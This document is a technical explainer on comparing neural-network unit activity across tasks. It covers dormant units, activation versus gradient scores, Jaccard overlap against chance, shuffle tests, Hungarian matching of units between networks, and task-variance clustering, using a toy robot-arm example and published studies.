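Unit u7 never fires in any of the three tasks, so it is neither shared nor specific. The analyst should count it separately from a unit like u8, which fires but never reaches a threshold of 0.5. Including dead units like u7 also distorts the percentages. At a threshold of 0.2, 25% of all eight units are shared, compared with 29% of the seven that ever fire. This gap grows quickly as the number of dead units rises, so leaving them out makes it easier to compare networks with different numbers of dead units.

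A "dead" unit is one that was never active on the recorded states. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different input distributions may lead to different conclusions about which units are dormant. For example, unit u7 might fire whenever the block slips but appear dead because no block slipped during the recordings.

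The evidence is mixed on whether dead units are spare capacity that the network could use to learn another task, or damage that would stop it from learning. He and Liu trained networks to choose the quality of streamed video while the available bandwidth kept switching between high and low, and most units that went dormant stayed that way. In contrast, He (2026), in *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took value networks from finished training runs and retrained them on an unrelated problem, predicting a number from 17 inputs. A network with many dormant units learned about as well as one with few, and about as well as a new network with random weights.

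He also found that an agent with ReLU units learned a simulated running task faster than one without activation functions, despite having more dormant units. He argues from this and similar findings that a zero output may be a meaningful response. The comparison is weak evidence, because a network without activation functions can compute only linear functions of its input, and that limit alone could explain the slower learning. The claim is still plausible, since a unit that detects a slipping block, for example, should output zero most of the time.

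#### Units that are always on

A ReLU unit that is on in every recorded state outputs *w* · *x* + *b* in those states, which is a linear function of its inputs. One could delete the unit, connect its inputs directly to the next layer with suitable weights, and get the same actions in those states.

A unit can be always on simply because it has a large bias. The gripper unit's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so its weighted sum before the bias can't fall below −1. With a bias of 1.5 instead of −0.3, the unit would output at least 0.5 whatever the arm was doing. At any threshold below 0.5, it would count as shared even among tasks that had nothing in common. Unit u1, with frequencies of 0.90 and above, may be close to this.

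A unit that is active on nearly every state can still matter to the policy, because the next layer receives its output. But its frequency doesn't show whether the tasks use it in the same way. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on every reaching state and 3 on every grasping state. Its frequency is 1 in both tasks, so it would count as shared. Its variance within each task is zero, so a cutoff on variance would label it inactive in both. Yet its output is enough to identify the current task without error, and later layers may receive the task label through it. It is therefore worth comparing means across tasks before counting units with frequencies above about 0.99 as shared.

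#### Active units with negligible outgoing weights

When ReDo resets a unit, it sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect on the next layer until training changes those weights. The unit may still be active in half of all states, so thresholding activations recorded at that point could count it as shared by every task.

A simple check is to multiply a unit's mean activation by the norm (size) of its vector of outgoing weights. A unit with a mean of 2 and an outgoing norm of 0.001 scores 0.002, while one with a mean of 0.3 and an outgoing norm of 1.5 scores 0.45. Multiplying a unit's activation by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves this product unchanged. However, the product reflects only the unit's contribution to the next layer. If that contribution has no effect on later layers, the product overstates the unit's importance.

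### Activation size against gradients

Does a small output at least show that a unit doesn't matter? Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that in complex architectures it often doesn't. They give three reasons:

1. Residual networks add a block's output to its input. A value recorded after the addition mixes the two, so it may be large even if the units inside the block contributed little.
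2. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output close to zero doesn't mean that a unit is off.
3. Normalization layers rescale values across the whole layer, so the size of one unit's output no longer reflects that unit alone.

One study added a residual structure, a leaky ReLU and layer normalization separately to SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and trained each version to make a simulated dog walk. It reports that the dormant-neuron score became unreliable in all three cases.

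Their alternative, GraMa, has the same form as the dormant-neuron score but replaces the unit's output with a gradient. For each input, it takes the size of the gradient of the training loss with respect to the unit's output, which measures how much the loss would change if that output moved slightly. The score is the average for the unit divided by the average for its layer:

*G* = (unit's average gradient size) / (layer's average gradient size)

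A unit counts as inactive if *G* is at or below a threshold. In most experiments, the threshold was 0.01 for GraMa and 0.02 for the dormant-neuron score.

The most directly relevant test for activation masks is a pruning experiment on BRO-net, a residual network with layer normalization. While the agent learned the dog-walking task, the team removed the units that each score marked as inactive. Over four runs, removing units with small gradients reduced performance only slightly, and removing units with small activations reduced it more. So some units with small activations were useful. The comparison is fair only if the team removed similar numbers of units under the two scores, since removing more units should do more harm regardless of which ones.

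The team also compared the scores as guides for resetting units, on four tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Resets guided by gradients raised performance by 8% to 21% over the same network without resets. Resets guided by activations raised it by 17% on one task and lowered it by 4% to 8% on the other three. With three runs per task, those losses were about as large as the spread between runs, so they may be noise. The gradients' advantage is more convincing because it appeared on all four tasks.

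This matters less for a small policy with ordinary ReLU layers. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that a dead ReLU unit, one with a dormant-neuron score of exactly zero, also has a gradient score of zero. The two scores may still give different results for units that are only weakly active.

A threshold on gradients also depends on how a unit is scaled. If a unit's output becomes 10 times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth as large, a given change in the output has a tenth of its former effect on the loss, so the gradient is a tenth as large. A unit could therefore pass a threshold on its activation or its gradient just because of its scale. Multiplying the output by its gradient avoids this because the two changes cancel.

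A larger concern is that Liu, Wu and colleagues measure how much a unit can still learn, not how much it contributes to the current action. If a policy has little left to learn about reaching, the loss may barely change after a small change to a unit that reaching depends on. For a frozen policy, the gradient of the network's output is more relevant than the gradient of its loss.

He and Liu take this approach. They add up the network's outputs over a batch of states, compute the gradient of that total with respect to a unit's incoming weights, and average the absolute values. They use the outputs rather than the loss partly because the gradient of the loss can vanish even for a unit with substantial output. They call a unit silent only if this average is at most 0.05 and its dormant-neuron score is at most 0.5. A score of 0.5 is half the layer's average, which is far more permissive than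 the 0.02 used with ReDo, so the gradient threshold determines much of the selection.

For a policy that ends in a softmax, their measure would have to use the values before the softmax. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero for every unit.

He and Liu tested their measure by resetting silent units during training. This improved a viewing-quality score by 178% when bandwidth switched abruptly between high and low, and by 1.6% on recordings of real networks. The results suggest that the silent units were good candidates for resetting, at least when conditions change a lot. They don't show that the same cutoffs would separate the units a policy needs for one task from those it needs for another.

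### How studies of robot policies have set their cutoffs

Published studies of robot policies don't seem to use the simple method of computing how often each unit is active in each task and applying a cutoff. Sharma and colleagues computed these frequencies, but for Atari games. The closest robot study, by Feldotto and colleagues, applies a threshold to the similarity between units instead of to each unit's activity.

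Researchers trained networks with six hidden layers of 48 ReLU units to move the tip of a simulated three-joint arm to a target in a vertical plane. For each of 20 networks, they recorded every unit's outputs over hundreds of episodes and divided them by that unit's maximum. The distance between two units is the difference between their series of outputs within an episode, averaged over episodes. Units with a small distance between them rise and fall together, so one of them may be redundant. The researchers grouped such units and merged each group into one unit if the distance within the group was below a fraction τ of the largest distance.

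They then raised τ and observed the effect on the arm. At τ = 0, merging removed only silent units, which made the networks significantly smaller without affecting performance. Raising τ to 0.1 still had no strong effect. Between 0.1 and about 0.2, the merged networks were much less accurate at first but needed hardly any extra retraining to recover. Above that, retraining took much longer, which the team interpreted as a loss of relevant information. They chose τ = 0.2.

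This 0.2 is unrelated to the 0.2 in the eight-unit example, which is a cutoff on frequency. The study also suggests that the raw number of active units may mean little. Networks that started with 128, 256 or 512 units per layer shrank to about the same size after one round of merging. After three rounds, those that started with 256 or 512 averaged about 52 units in the first layer and 10 in the fifth. A mask for a wide network could therefore include many shared units that are near copies of each other.

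*How Do You Act?* uses no cutoff. It records every unit of a ReLU network at each time step and computes the correlation between the unit's output and the action. Rescaling a unit doesn't change this correlation, so it would be legitimate to threshold it. But its meaning seems to vary with the task. When the researchers disabled parts of the network, strong correlations in the remaining units tended to accompany low scores at swinging up a pole on a cart, but high scores at swinging up a pendulum. A single cutoff would therefore be hard to justify for both tasks.

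Feldotto and colleagues' method for choosing a threshold would also work for frequencies. The analyst could raise the cutoff in steps, set the units below it to zero in each task, and stop before performance falls. In the eight-unit example, u8 is on in 12% of grasping states and u6 in 15%. If the arm could still grasp with u8 set to zero, but not with both units set to zero, the cutoff for grasping would lie between 0.12 and 0.15. Any later test of the labels should use new episodes, because the analyst has already used the old ones to choose the cutoff.

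This procedure assumes that the units a task needs least are those that fire least often. If grasping depends on a unit that fires in only 2% of states, performance will collapse once the cutoff rises above 2%. Keeping the cutoff below that would count nearly every other unit as active, so no single frequency cutoff suits the task.

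## Comparing the masks of different tasks

Each task's mask lists the units active in that task. If *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ are the sets of active units for three tasks, the shared units are those in all three sets, *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ *M*₃. Partly shared units are in exactly two of the sets, and units specific to task 1 are in *M*₁ but in neither *M*₂ nor *M*₃.

A unit's entries across the masks also form a code. In the eight-unit example, with a threshold of 0.2 and the tasks in the order reach, grasp, place, units u1 and u2 have the code 111. The codes of u3, u4 and u5 are 100, 010 and 001, while u6 and u8 have 101 and the dead unit u7 has 000. *K* tasks allow 2ᴷ codes. Excluding the all-zero code leaves 2ᴷ − 1 classes of units that are active in at least one task: one shared class, *K* task-specific classes and 2ᴷ − *K* − 2 partly shared classes.

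Three tasks give seven classes, which are easy to list. The six Atari games that Sharma and colleagues recorded would give 63, of which 56 are partly shared. Ten tasks would give 1,023 classes, about eight times the number of hidden units in a policy with two layers of 64. Beyond four or five tasks, the results are easier to read if you count the tasks in which each unit is active and plot how many units have each count.

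The proportions also depend on how many tasks the analyst compares. Suppose each mask contains a random half of the units. With three tasks, 12.5% of units would be shared and 37.5% task-specific. With six tasks, the figures would be 1.6% and 9.4%. Both percentages can fall without any change in the network, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tasks aren't comparable.

### Jaccard index and containment

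The Jaccard index measures how similar two masks are. It divides the number of units in both masks by the number in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index is 0 if the masks have no units in common and 1 if they are identical. At a threshold of 0.2, reaching and placing each have five active units and share four of them (u1, u2, u6 and u8). Six units are active in at least one of the two tasks, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives the index for each pair of tasks at four thresholds.

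| Threshold | Reach and grasp | Reach and place | Grasp and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the similarity index for reaching and placing is twice that of either task with grasping, but at 0.1 all three pairs have the same index. The difference comes entirely from u6 and u8, which are active in 15% and 12% of grasping states and so enter the grasping mask only at the lower threshold. The result at 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that reaching and placing share more units because both involve moving the arm through free space.

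Trying every threshold, rather than only 0.1 and 0.2, shows that reaching and placing have the highest index of the three pairs at every threshold from 0.12 up to but not including 0.70. The result at 0.2 is therefore less sensitive to the choice of threshold than the comparison with 0.1 suggests, although it could still be a coincidence.

The Jaccard index has an awkward property when masks differ in size. Grasping has only three active units at 0.2, so its index with reaching could not exceed 3/5, even if reaching used all three. One-sided containment avoids this by dividing by the size of one mask:

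*C*(*A* in *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Two of the three grasping units are also active in reaching, so the containment of grasping in reaching is 0.67. The containment of reaching in grasping is 2/5, or 0.40.

Containment suits questions that have a direction. For example, if training on a new task might damage an old one, the relevant measure is the share of the old task's units that the new task also uses, regardless of how many other units the new task needs. The Jaccard index suits the question of whether two tasks use largely the same units overall.

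Some studies divide the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which gives the larger of the two containments. He and Liu define this "overlap coefficient" to compare sets of inactive units from successive rounds of training. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which compares the parts of a language model that serve different tasks, uses both this measure and the Jaccard index. Using both is sensible because the overlap coefficient can be misleading by itself. A mask with a single unit scores either 0 or 1 against any other mask, and a mask that includes nearly every unit will contain almost any other mask.

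The choice between containment and the Jaccard index hardly matters if the masks have equal sizes, because each can then be calculated from the other. *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (2026) takes the 100 neurons with the highest average firing rate in each context and computes the Jaccard index. If two contexts share 50 of their 100 neurons, the containment is 0.50 in both directions and the Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33. A containment of *s* corresponds to a Jaccard index of *s*/(2 − *s*). Since the values differ, one has to know which measure a paper reports.

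### How much overlap chance produces

Two masks that have nothing to do with each other will still share units. Suppose one contains *a* of the *N* units and the other contains *b* units drawn at random. Each of the *b* units has a probability of *a*/*N* of being in the first mask, so the expected overlap is

*ab*/*N*

For reaching and placing at 0.2, this is 5 × 5/8, or about 3.1 units. The observed overlap is four. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that the overlap is *x*:

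*P*(*x*) = C(*a*, *x*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) / C(*N*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of *n*. There are 56 ways to choose five units out of eight. Fifteen of them share exactly four units with the reaching mask and one shares all five, so the probability of an overlap of four or more is 16/56, or 0.29. An overlap this large is thus unremarkable, however stable it is across thresholds.

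Without the dead unit, the expected overlap rises to 25/7, or about 3.6, and the probability to 11/21, or 0.52. Counting dead units makes overlap look more impressive than it is, because random masks could include them but real ones never do. The effect is larger when more units are dead. In a layer of 64 units with 32 dead, two tasks that each use 16 units would share four by chance on average if all 64 units were counted, but eight if only the live ones were. Counting all 64 would therefore make an overlap of eight look like twice the chance level, even though chance alone would produce it.

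Comparing the masks of several tasks requires several tests, which are not independent. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the hypergeometric test to check whether the neurons that best detect a label, such as an emotion, in speech also detect it in text. The usual ways of combining results across labels assume independence, but all the scores come from the same activations, so the study reports the largest p-value among the labels instead. An analyst comparing three tasks could likewise report the largest p-value among the three pairs.

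The test also assumes that units are independent draws. This is doubtful in a wide policy, since Feldotto and colleagues found that such networks contain many near copies of the same unit. If ten copies enter or leave a mask together, the test counts about one piece of evidence as ten, and the resulting probabilities are too small. One could merge near copies before testing.

For large layers, there is a convenient formula for the Jaccard index of two random masks. If each contains a share *p* of the units, then a share *p*² is in both and 2*p* − *p*² is in at least one, so

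*J* ≈ *p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

If two masks each have 10% of units active, their Jaccard index is about 0.05 by chance. It is 0.25 with 40% active and 0.82 with 90%. An index of 0.5 could therefore be strong evidence that the tasks share units if few units are active, or evidence that they tend to use different units if most are.

In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) trained image classifiers on tasks in turn and gave each task a mask of its most important filters (the units of such a network). The Jaccard index between tasks was typically 0.3 to 0.5, which they call moderate and interpret as a balance between sharing knowledge and avoiding interference. Their masks kept 10% or 20% of the filters, depending on the dataset. Random masks of those sizes would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 or 0.11, so the sharing looks substantial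 by comparison.

With very sparse masks, though, overlap can easily exceed chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared thousands of circuits, which are sets of connections meant to explain a network's behaviour. The circuits came from different but defensible ways of running the same kind of analysis. The average Jaccard index between them was 0.14, about 45 times the 0.0031 expected by chance at the median circuit size, yet the median pair had only 4% of its connections in common. The paper concludes that exceeding chance at this scale proves little.

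Pooling layers when computing chance overlap causes a different error. Suppose a policy has two layers of 64 units, and two tasks each use 40 units in the first layer and eight in the second. Treating all 128 units as one pool gives an expected overlap of 48 × 48/128 = 18. Computing it layer by layer gives 40 × 40/64 + 8 × 8/64 = 26. If the tasks shared 26 units, the overlap would look higher than chance under the pooled estimate, but only because both tasks use more units in the first layer. It is safer to compute chance overlap in each layer and add the results.

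### Splitting the data and shuffling the labels

Chance overlap gives a lower reference point. To get an upper one, the analyst can randomly split one task's episodes into two halves, build a mask from each half and compare the masks. Two masks for the same task should be identical, so any difference between them comes from noise. If the two masks for reaching have an index of only 0.7, an index of 0.67 between reaching and placing is about as high as the data allow.

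Splitting the eight-unit data in half would show this. The ten episodes were equivalent to about 20 independent observations, so each half is equivalent to about ten. Unit u6 fires in 15% of grasping states, and in a sample of ten independent states its measured firing rate has an 18% chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.2. The two halves would therefore disagree about u6 roughly 30% of the time. If u6 and u8 were both above the threshold in one half and below it in the other, the index between the two halves of the grasping data would be 3/5. Averaging the index over many splits gives a more stable figure.

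The halves also contain less data than the full recordings, which lowers the overlap between their masks. For a fair comparison, one should also compute the overlap between reaching and placing from half of each task's recordings.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses both reference points in a study of how language models rate text. In one model, Gemma-3-12B, the sets of important connections found from two random halves of the same task had an index of 22.4% for one task and 25.6% for another, compared with 0.5% to 6.8% for random connections. In that model, an overlap of 20% between different tasks would be almost as high as the overlap between two halves of the same task, even though 20% looks low by itself.

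The same study found that tasks overlapped more in the components they used than in the connections between them, and suggested that they reuse components but route information through them differently. That may be true, but a network has far fewer components than connections, so the top connections are likely to touch a large share of the components, which raises the component overlap expected by chance.

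The analyst can also shuffle the task labels to test whether the two masks differ more than those of two arbitrary groups of episodes would. This involves pooling ten reaching and ten grasping episodes, splitting them at random into two groups of ten, building a mask for each group and computing the Jaccard index. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what the index would be if the task made no difference. There are 184,756 ways to split the episodes, so the test can detect quite small differences. If every episode contains both phases, the analyst can instead swap the two labels within randomly chosen episodes, which allows 1,024 arrangements for ten episodes. In either case, the analyst has to shuffle whole episodes or phases, not single time steps.

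The shuffled index is usually high. Unit u3 fires in 80% of reaching states and 5% of grasping states, so in an even mixture of the two it fires in about 43% and counts as active in both shuffled groups. The same happens to u4, so the two shuffled masks are nearly identical. The real index of 0.33 would be far below the shuffled index. This would show that the masks differ between the tasks, but the difference could come entirely from the states the arm visits.

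One can also shuffle labels to test whether some tasks belong together, but this requires more tasks than most studies of policies have. With three tasks, there are only three possible pairs, so a prediction that reaching and placing are the most alike would be right a third of the time by chance. The study of speech and text had the same problem when it shuffled labels to test whether matching ones overlapped more than mismatched ones. With five emotions there were 120 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/120. With two genders it was 1/2, too large for the test to be useful.

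### Two language-model studies

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans rely on the same neurons in a language model. The study uses 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

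Their mask for each task contains the 0.1% of neurons estimated to contribute most to the answer. To score the neurons, they paired each problem with a slightly different version that has a different correct answer, such as 130 − 129 instead of 132 − 129. They then multiplied the change in each neuron's output between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. Unlike activation size, this score doesn't depend on how the neuron is scaled.

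The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test the difference, the team shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times. They repeated the comparison with masks of other sizes, and the difference remained significant (*p* < 0.0001) at all four cutoffs. The last column of the table gives the value expected by chance, *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Neurons in each mask | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Random masks |
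|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The finding holds at all the cutoffs tested, but it weakens as the masks grow, with the ratio falling from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues suggest that larger masks include less specialised neurons, and they note that large sets drawn from a limited pool tend to overlap more. The top row alone would therefore give a much stronger impression of separate modules than the bottom row alone.

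The 3% overlap between tasks from different domains supports the team's conclusion that domains use largely distinct neurons, but it is also about 60 times the overlap expected by chance. In the smallest model, each mask has 1,311 neurons, and two random masks of that size would have one or two in common. Two tasks from different domains share about 80, and two from the same domain share about 260. The important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which raises the chance level somewhat, but even if they all lay in a tenth of the layers, it would reach only about 0.5%. So there seems to be a small common core as well as a division by domain. Shuffling domain labels can't reveal that core because it tests only the difference between the average overlap within domains and the average across them.

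Some tasks within a domain are also nearly duplicates. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Such pairs would help produce a significant result even if the other tasks in the domain had few neurons in common. Dissimilar tasks in one domain, such as arithmetic and reading code, also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, which is stronger evidence for the division. Interventions support it as well. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

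In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) aimed to run language models on small devices by loading only the most useful neurons. They gave Llama3.2-3B prompts for question answering, summarising and translation, and selected the 40% of neurons in each layer with the largest absolute activations. To measure consistency within a task, they divided its prompts into ten groups of ten and compared the groups. Overlap was 58.6% to 69.5% within tasks and 24% to 26% across tasks. They concluded that each task activates its own specialised subset of neurons.

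Whether the cross-task figure is low depends on the overlap measure, which Kabakibo and colleagues don't define where they report these results. If it is the Jaccard index, random masks of this density would score 0.4/1.6, or 25%, so the neurons active in one task would be unrelated to those active in another. If it is the share of one mask that is also in the other, chance is 40%, and two tasks would share fewer neurons than expected by chance. The within-task figures are above chance on either reading, so the masks carry information about the task.

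The same paper also reports an overlap of 68% to 72% between pairs of tasks for the top 40% of neurons, as evidence for a core of neurons that all tasks use. No single measure of the same masks could give both this result and the near-chance overlap, so the two analyses must differ in a way the description omits. The higher figure is easier to believe, because a neuron with large incoming weights and small outgoing ones will have large activations in every task, which raises the overlap above chance whether or not the tasks have anything in common. Lists that number the neurons differently would give an overlap almost exactly at the chance level, so that explanation would be worth ruling out first.

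### Matching units between separately trained networks

So far, the masks have come from a single network. Unit numbers don't correspond between separately trained networks, because reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's output, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out. For example, swapping units 12 and 40, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the policy's behavior. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings, and training doesn't favor any of them.

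Comparing masks by index therefore fails. If we copy a policy and shuffle the units of the copy, the two networks still choose the same actions in every state. But the Jaccard index between their reaching masks would be close to *p*/(2 − *p*), the value for random masks, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the policies have nothing in common.

The remedy is to pair units that behave alike. The analyst passes the same reference states through both networks and computes the correlation between each unit in network A and each unit in network B. The best pairing is the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, an approach from *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of whether separately trained networks learn the same features. An invented example with three units in each network shows why this takes some care:

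| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pairing by index gives a total of 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.1. Taking the highest correlation first pairs A1 with B2, then A3 with B1, and leaves A2 with B3, for a total of 1.9. The best assignment pairs A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.3. It matches B2 with A2 even though B2 correlates more strongly with A1, because A1 has a good alternative in B3 and A2 has none.

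Checking every assignment is feasible for three units but not for 64. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, or about 260,000 for a layer of 64. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains how to match layers of different sizes by adding dummy units, with a large penalty for matching them, until the layers are equal. Dummy units also help when a layer has dead units, which the analyst has to remove before matching because their correlation with other units is undefined. Removing them can leave the layers unequal, and dummy units make up the difference.

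One could also match each unit in A to its closest unit in B, even if several units in A share the same match. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) calls this semi-matching and points out that the result depends on which network one starts from. In the example, A1 and A2 would both be matched to B2, and B3 would have no partner.

*Prism* (2026) shows that many-to-one matching can fail badly. The study transferred a strategy between two game-playing agents, trained with different algorithms, by mapping the 64 learned "concepts" of one to those of the other. Keeping the original numbering won 9.2% of games, about as many as an agent that moved at random, while Hungarian matching won 68.8%. Mapping each concept to its nearest neighbour won 97.2%, but only because all 64 concepts mapped to the same one and the agent repeated a single action. Presumably the opponent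 was weak enough to lose to that.

Random one-to-one mappings in *Prism* had an average win rate of 48.4%, which the study could not reliably distinguish from the Hungarian result with five runs (*p* = 0.29). The results differed more clearly in consistency, with random mappings ranging from 0% to 96%. Win rates alone are therefore a poor guide to whether a matching is right.

Papers also measure similarity between units in several ways. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which merges separately trained networks, matches units by regression on their activations and found that correlation worked equally well. *Model Merging* (2026) describes matching units by their weights, which requires no recorded activations. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this by joining each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and minimising the squared distance between the lists. For ReLU policies,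 correlation seems the better choice because rescaling a unit changes these distances but not its correlations.

After matching units across two networks, the analyst can check whether units specific to grasping in one have partners specific to grasping in the other. Matching inflates this agreement because the algorithm searches for pairs that fire on the same states, so the analyst should match units on some episodes and compare their masks on others.

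Short recordings make false matches likely. If the data are equivalent to only 20 independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard error of about 0.23. The highest correlation among 64 unrelated candidates will then typically be 0.5 or more.

Some units may have no true counterpart. *Convergent Learning* found that one-to-one matching worked for many units, particularly those with the highest correlations, but not for all. This may be because the two networks use different numbers of units to represent the same information. The Hungarian algorithm still gives every unit a partner if the layers are equal in size, so it makes sense to set a minimum correlation and treat the units in any pair below it as unmatched.

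## Scoring units by degree instead of on or off

A mask records whether a unit is on during a task, but not whether its output varies during that task. Suppose a unit's output depends on where the block is during reaching, but stays at 1.5 during placing, wherever the block has to go. The unit is on in both tasks, so it counts as shared. But during placing it only adds a constant to the next layer's inputs, and changing that layer's biases would have the same effect.

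Graded scores keep some of the information lost when units are scored as on or off. The best-developed one measures how much a unit's output varies within each task. Another, designed for reinforcement learning, measures how closely a unit's activation tracks success.

### Task variance

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, credit the variance measure to Yang et al. (2019), who trained a single recurrent network on 20 short cognitive tasks. In one task, the network had to remember a direction. In another, it had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. A one-hot label told it which task to do. The calculation for one unit and one task has three steps:

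1. Run the network on the task under many conditions, such as different directions and strengths of the stimulus, with random noise switched off.
2. At each time step, compute the variance of the unit's output across the conditions.
3. Average these variances over the time steps.

In symbols, the task variance of a unit in task *A* is

TV(*A*) = average over *t* of Var*ⱼ*[*h*(*j*, *t*)]

where *h*(*j*, *t*) is the unit's output at time *t* under condition *j*.

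For a robot arm, the conditions could be four block positions for reaching and four target positions for placing. The table shows invented outputs for one unit at an early and a late time step.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, early | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reaching, late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Placing, early | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
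| Placing, late | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

The unit's task variance is 2 in reaching and 0.25 in placing. Its activation frequency is 0.375 in reaching and 1 in placing. A mask would therefore label the unit shared at a threshold of 0.2 and specific to placing at a threshold of 0.5, even though the unit distinguishes between positions mainly during reaching.

Task variance differs from the variance over all recorded states, which also counts changes over time. A unit whose output rises identically during every reach has a large variance over all states but a task variance of zero. Such a unit carries no information about the block, but the arm might need it for timing, so whether it should score zero depends on the question being studied.

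### Comparing two tasks

Fractional task variance (FTV) reduces the comparison of two tasks to one number:

FTV(*A*, *B*) = (TV(*A*) − TV(*B*)) / (TV(*A*) + TV(*B*))

It is 1 if the unit varies only in task *A*, −1 if it varies only in task *B*, and 0 if it varies equally in both. For the unit in the table, with reaching as task *A*, it is

(2 − 0.25) / (2 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78

Rescaling the unit multiplies both variances by the same factor, which cancels, so FTV avoids the main problem with a cutoff on variance.

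An FTV of zero means that a unit's output has the same variance in both tasks, but its average output can still differ. For example, a unit that outputs 0 or 2 in one task and 10 or 12 in the other, depending on the condition, has an FTV of zero, although its average output is 1 in the first task and 11 in the second. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), a benchmark of working memory that borrows the measure, describes a unit with an FTV of zero as equally active in both tasks, which is only loosely true.

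FTV also exaggerates tiny differences. A unit with a variance of 0.0001 in reaching and zero in placing gets the maximum score of 1. Yang's team therefore excluded units whose variances summed to less than 0.001 across all tasks, and reported that the exact cutoff made little difference. But whether a unit passes the cutoff depends on its scale. In a ReLU policy, it would be safer to multiply each variance by the squared norm of the unit's outgoing weights before applying a cutoff, since rescaling the unit leaves that product unchanged.

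### Clustering the profiles

The number of task pairs grows quickly with the number of tasks, and 20 tasks give 190 pairs. The alternative is to treat a unit's variances across all the tasks as a profile and look for groups of units with similar profiles.

The first step is to divide each profile by its largest entry, which removes the unit's scale and leaves its relative involvement in the tasks. The unit in the table has a task variance of 2 in reaching and 0.25 in placing. If its variance in grasping is 0.5, its normalised profile across reaching, grasping and placing is (1, 0.25, 0.125).

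The original study then used *k*-means clustering. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every profile to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its profiles, and repeats until the assignments settle. To choose *k*, the team tried every number from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the best silhouette score. For one unit, the score is

1 − (average distance to units in its own cluster) / (average distance to units in the nearest other cluster)

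when the first distance is the smaller one. Suppose two units have profiles (1, 0.1, 0.9) and (1, 0.2, 0.8), and a third has (0.1, 1, 0.1). The first two are 0.14 apart, while the first and third are 1.50 apart. If the first two form one cluster and the third is in another, the first unit scores about 0.91.

*k*-means returns clusters even when the profiles form a smooth continuum, so a control is useful. For their FTV analysis, Yang's team multiplied the network's activity by a random orthogonal matrix, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all the units but preserves the distances between states. The FTV distributions changed clearly after this rotation, so they depended on what individual units did and not just on the overall geometry of the activity. An analyst could rotate a robot policy's activity in the same way and cluster the resulting profiles.

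### What the method found in recurrent networks

In one of the original networks, which had 256 recurrent units, the team found about 15 clusters. Most clusters were selective for a subset of tasks with a common requirement, not for a single task. One cluster was selective for tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Another was selective for tasks that required comparing two stimuli, whether they were shown together or one after the other.

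Pairs of tasks also differed in how their units divided. When one task required an opposite response and the other a comparison of strengths, the FTV values clustered near −1 and 1, so most units belonged to one task or the other. Two other tasks used the same kinds of stimuli but required attention to different features. Their FTV values had peaks near −1, 0 and 1, which means that each task had its own units and both used a common group. In a third pair, every unit used to compare two stimuli at once was also used to compare them across a delay. A single overlap percentage would not distinguish these patterns.

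#### Dividing tasks into periods

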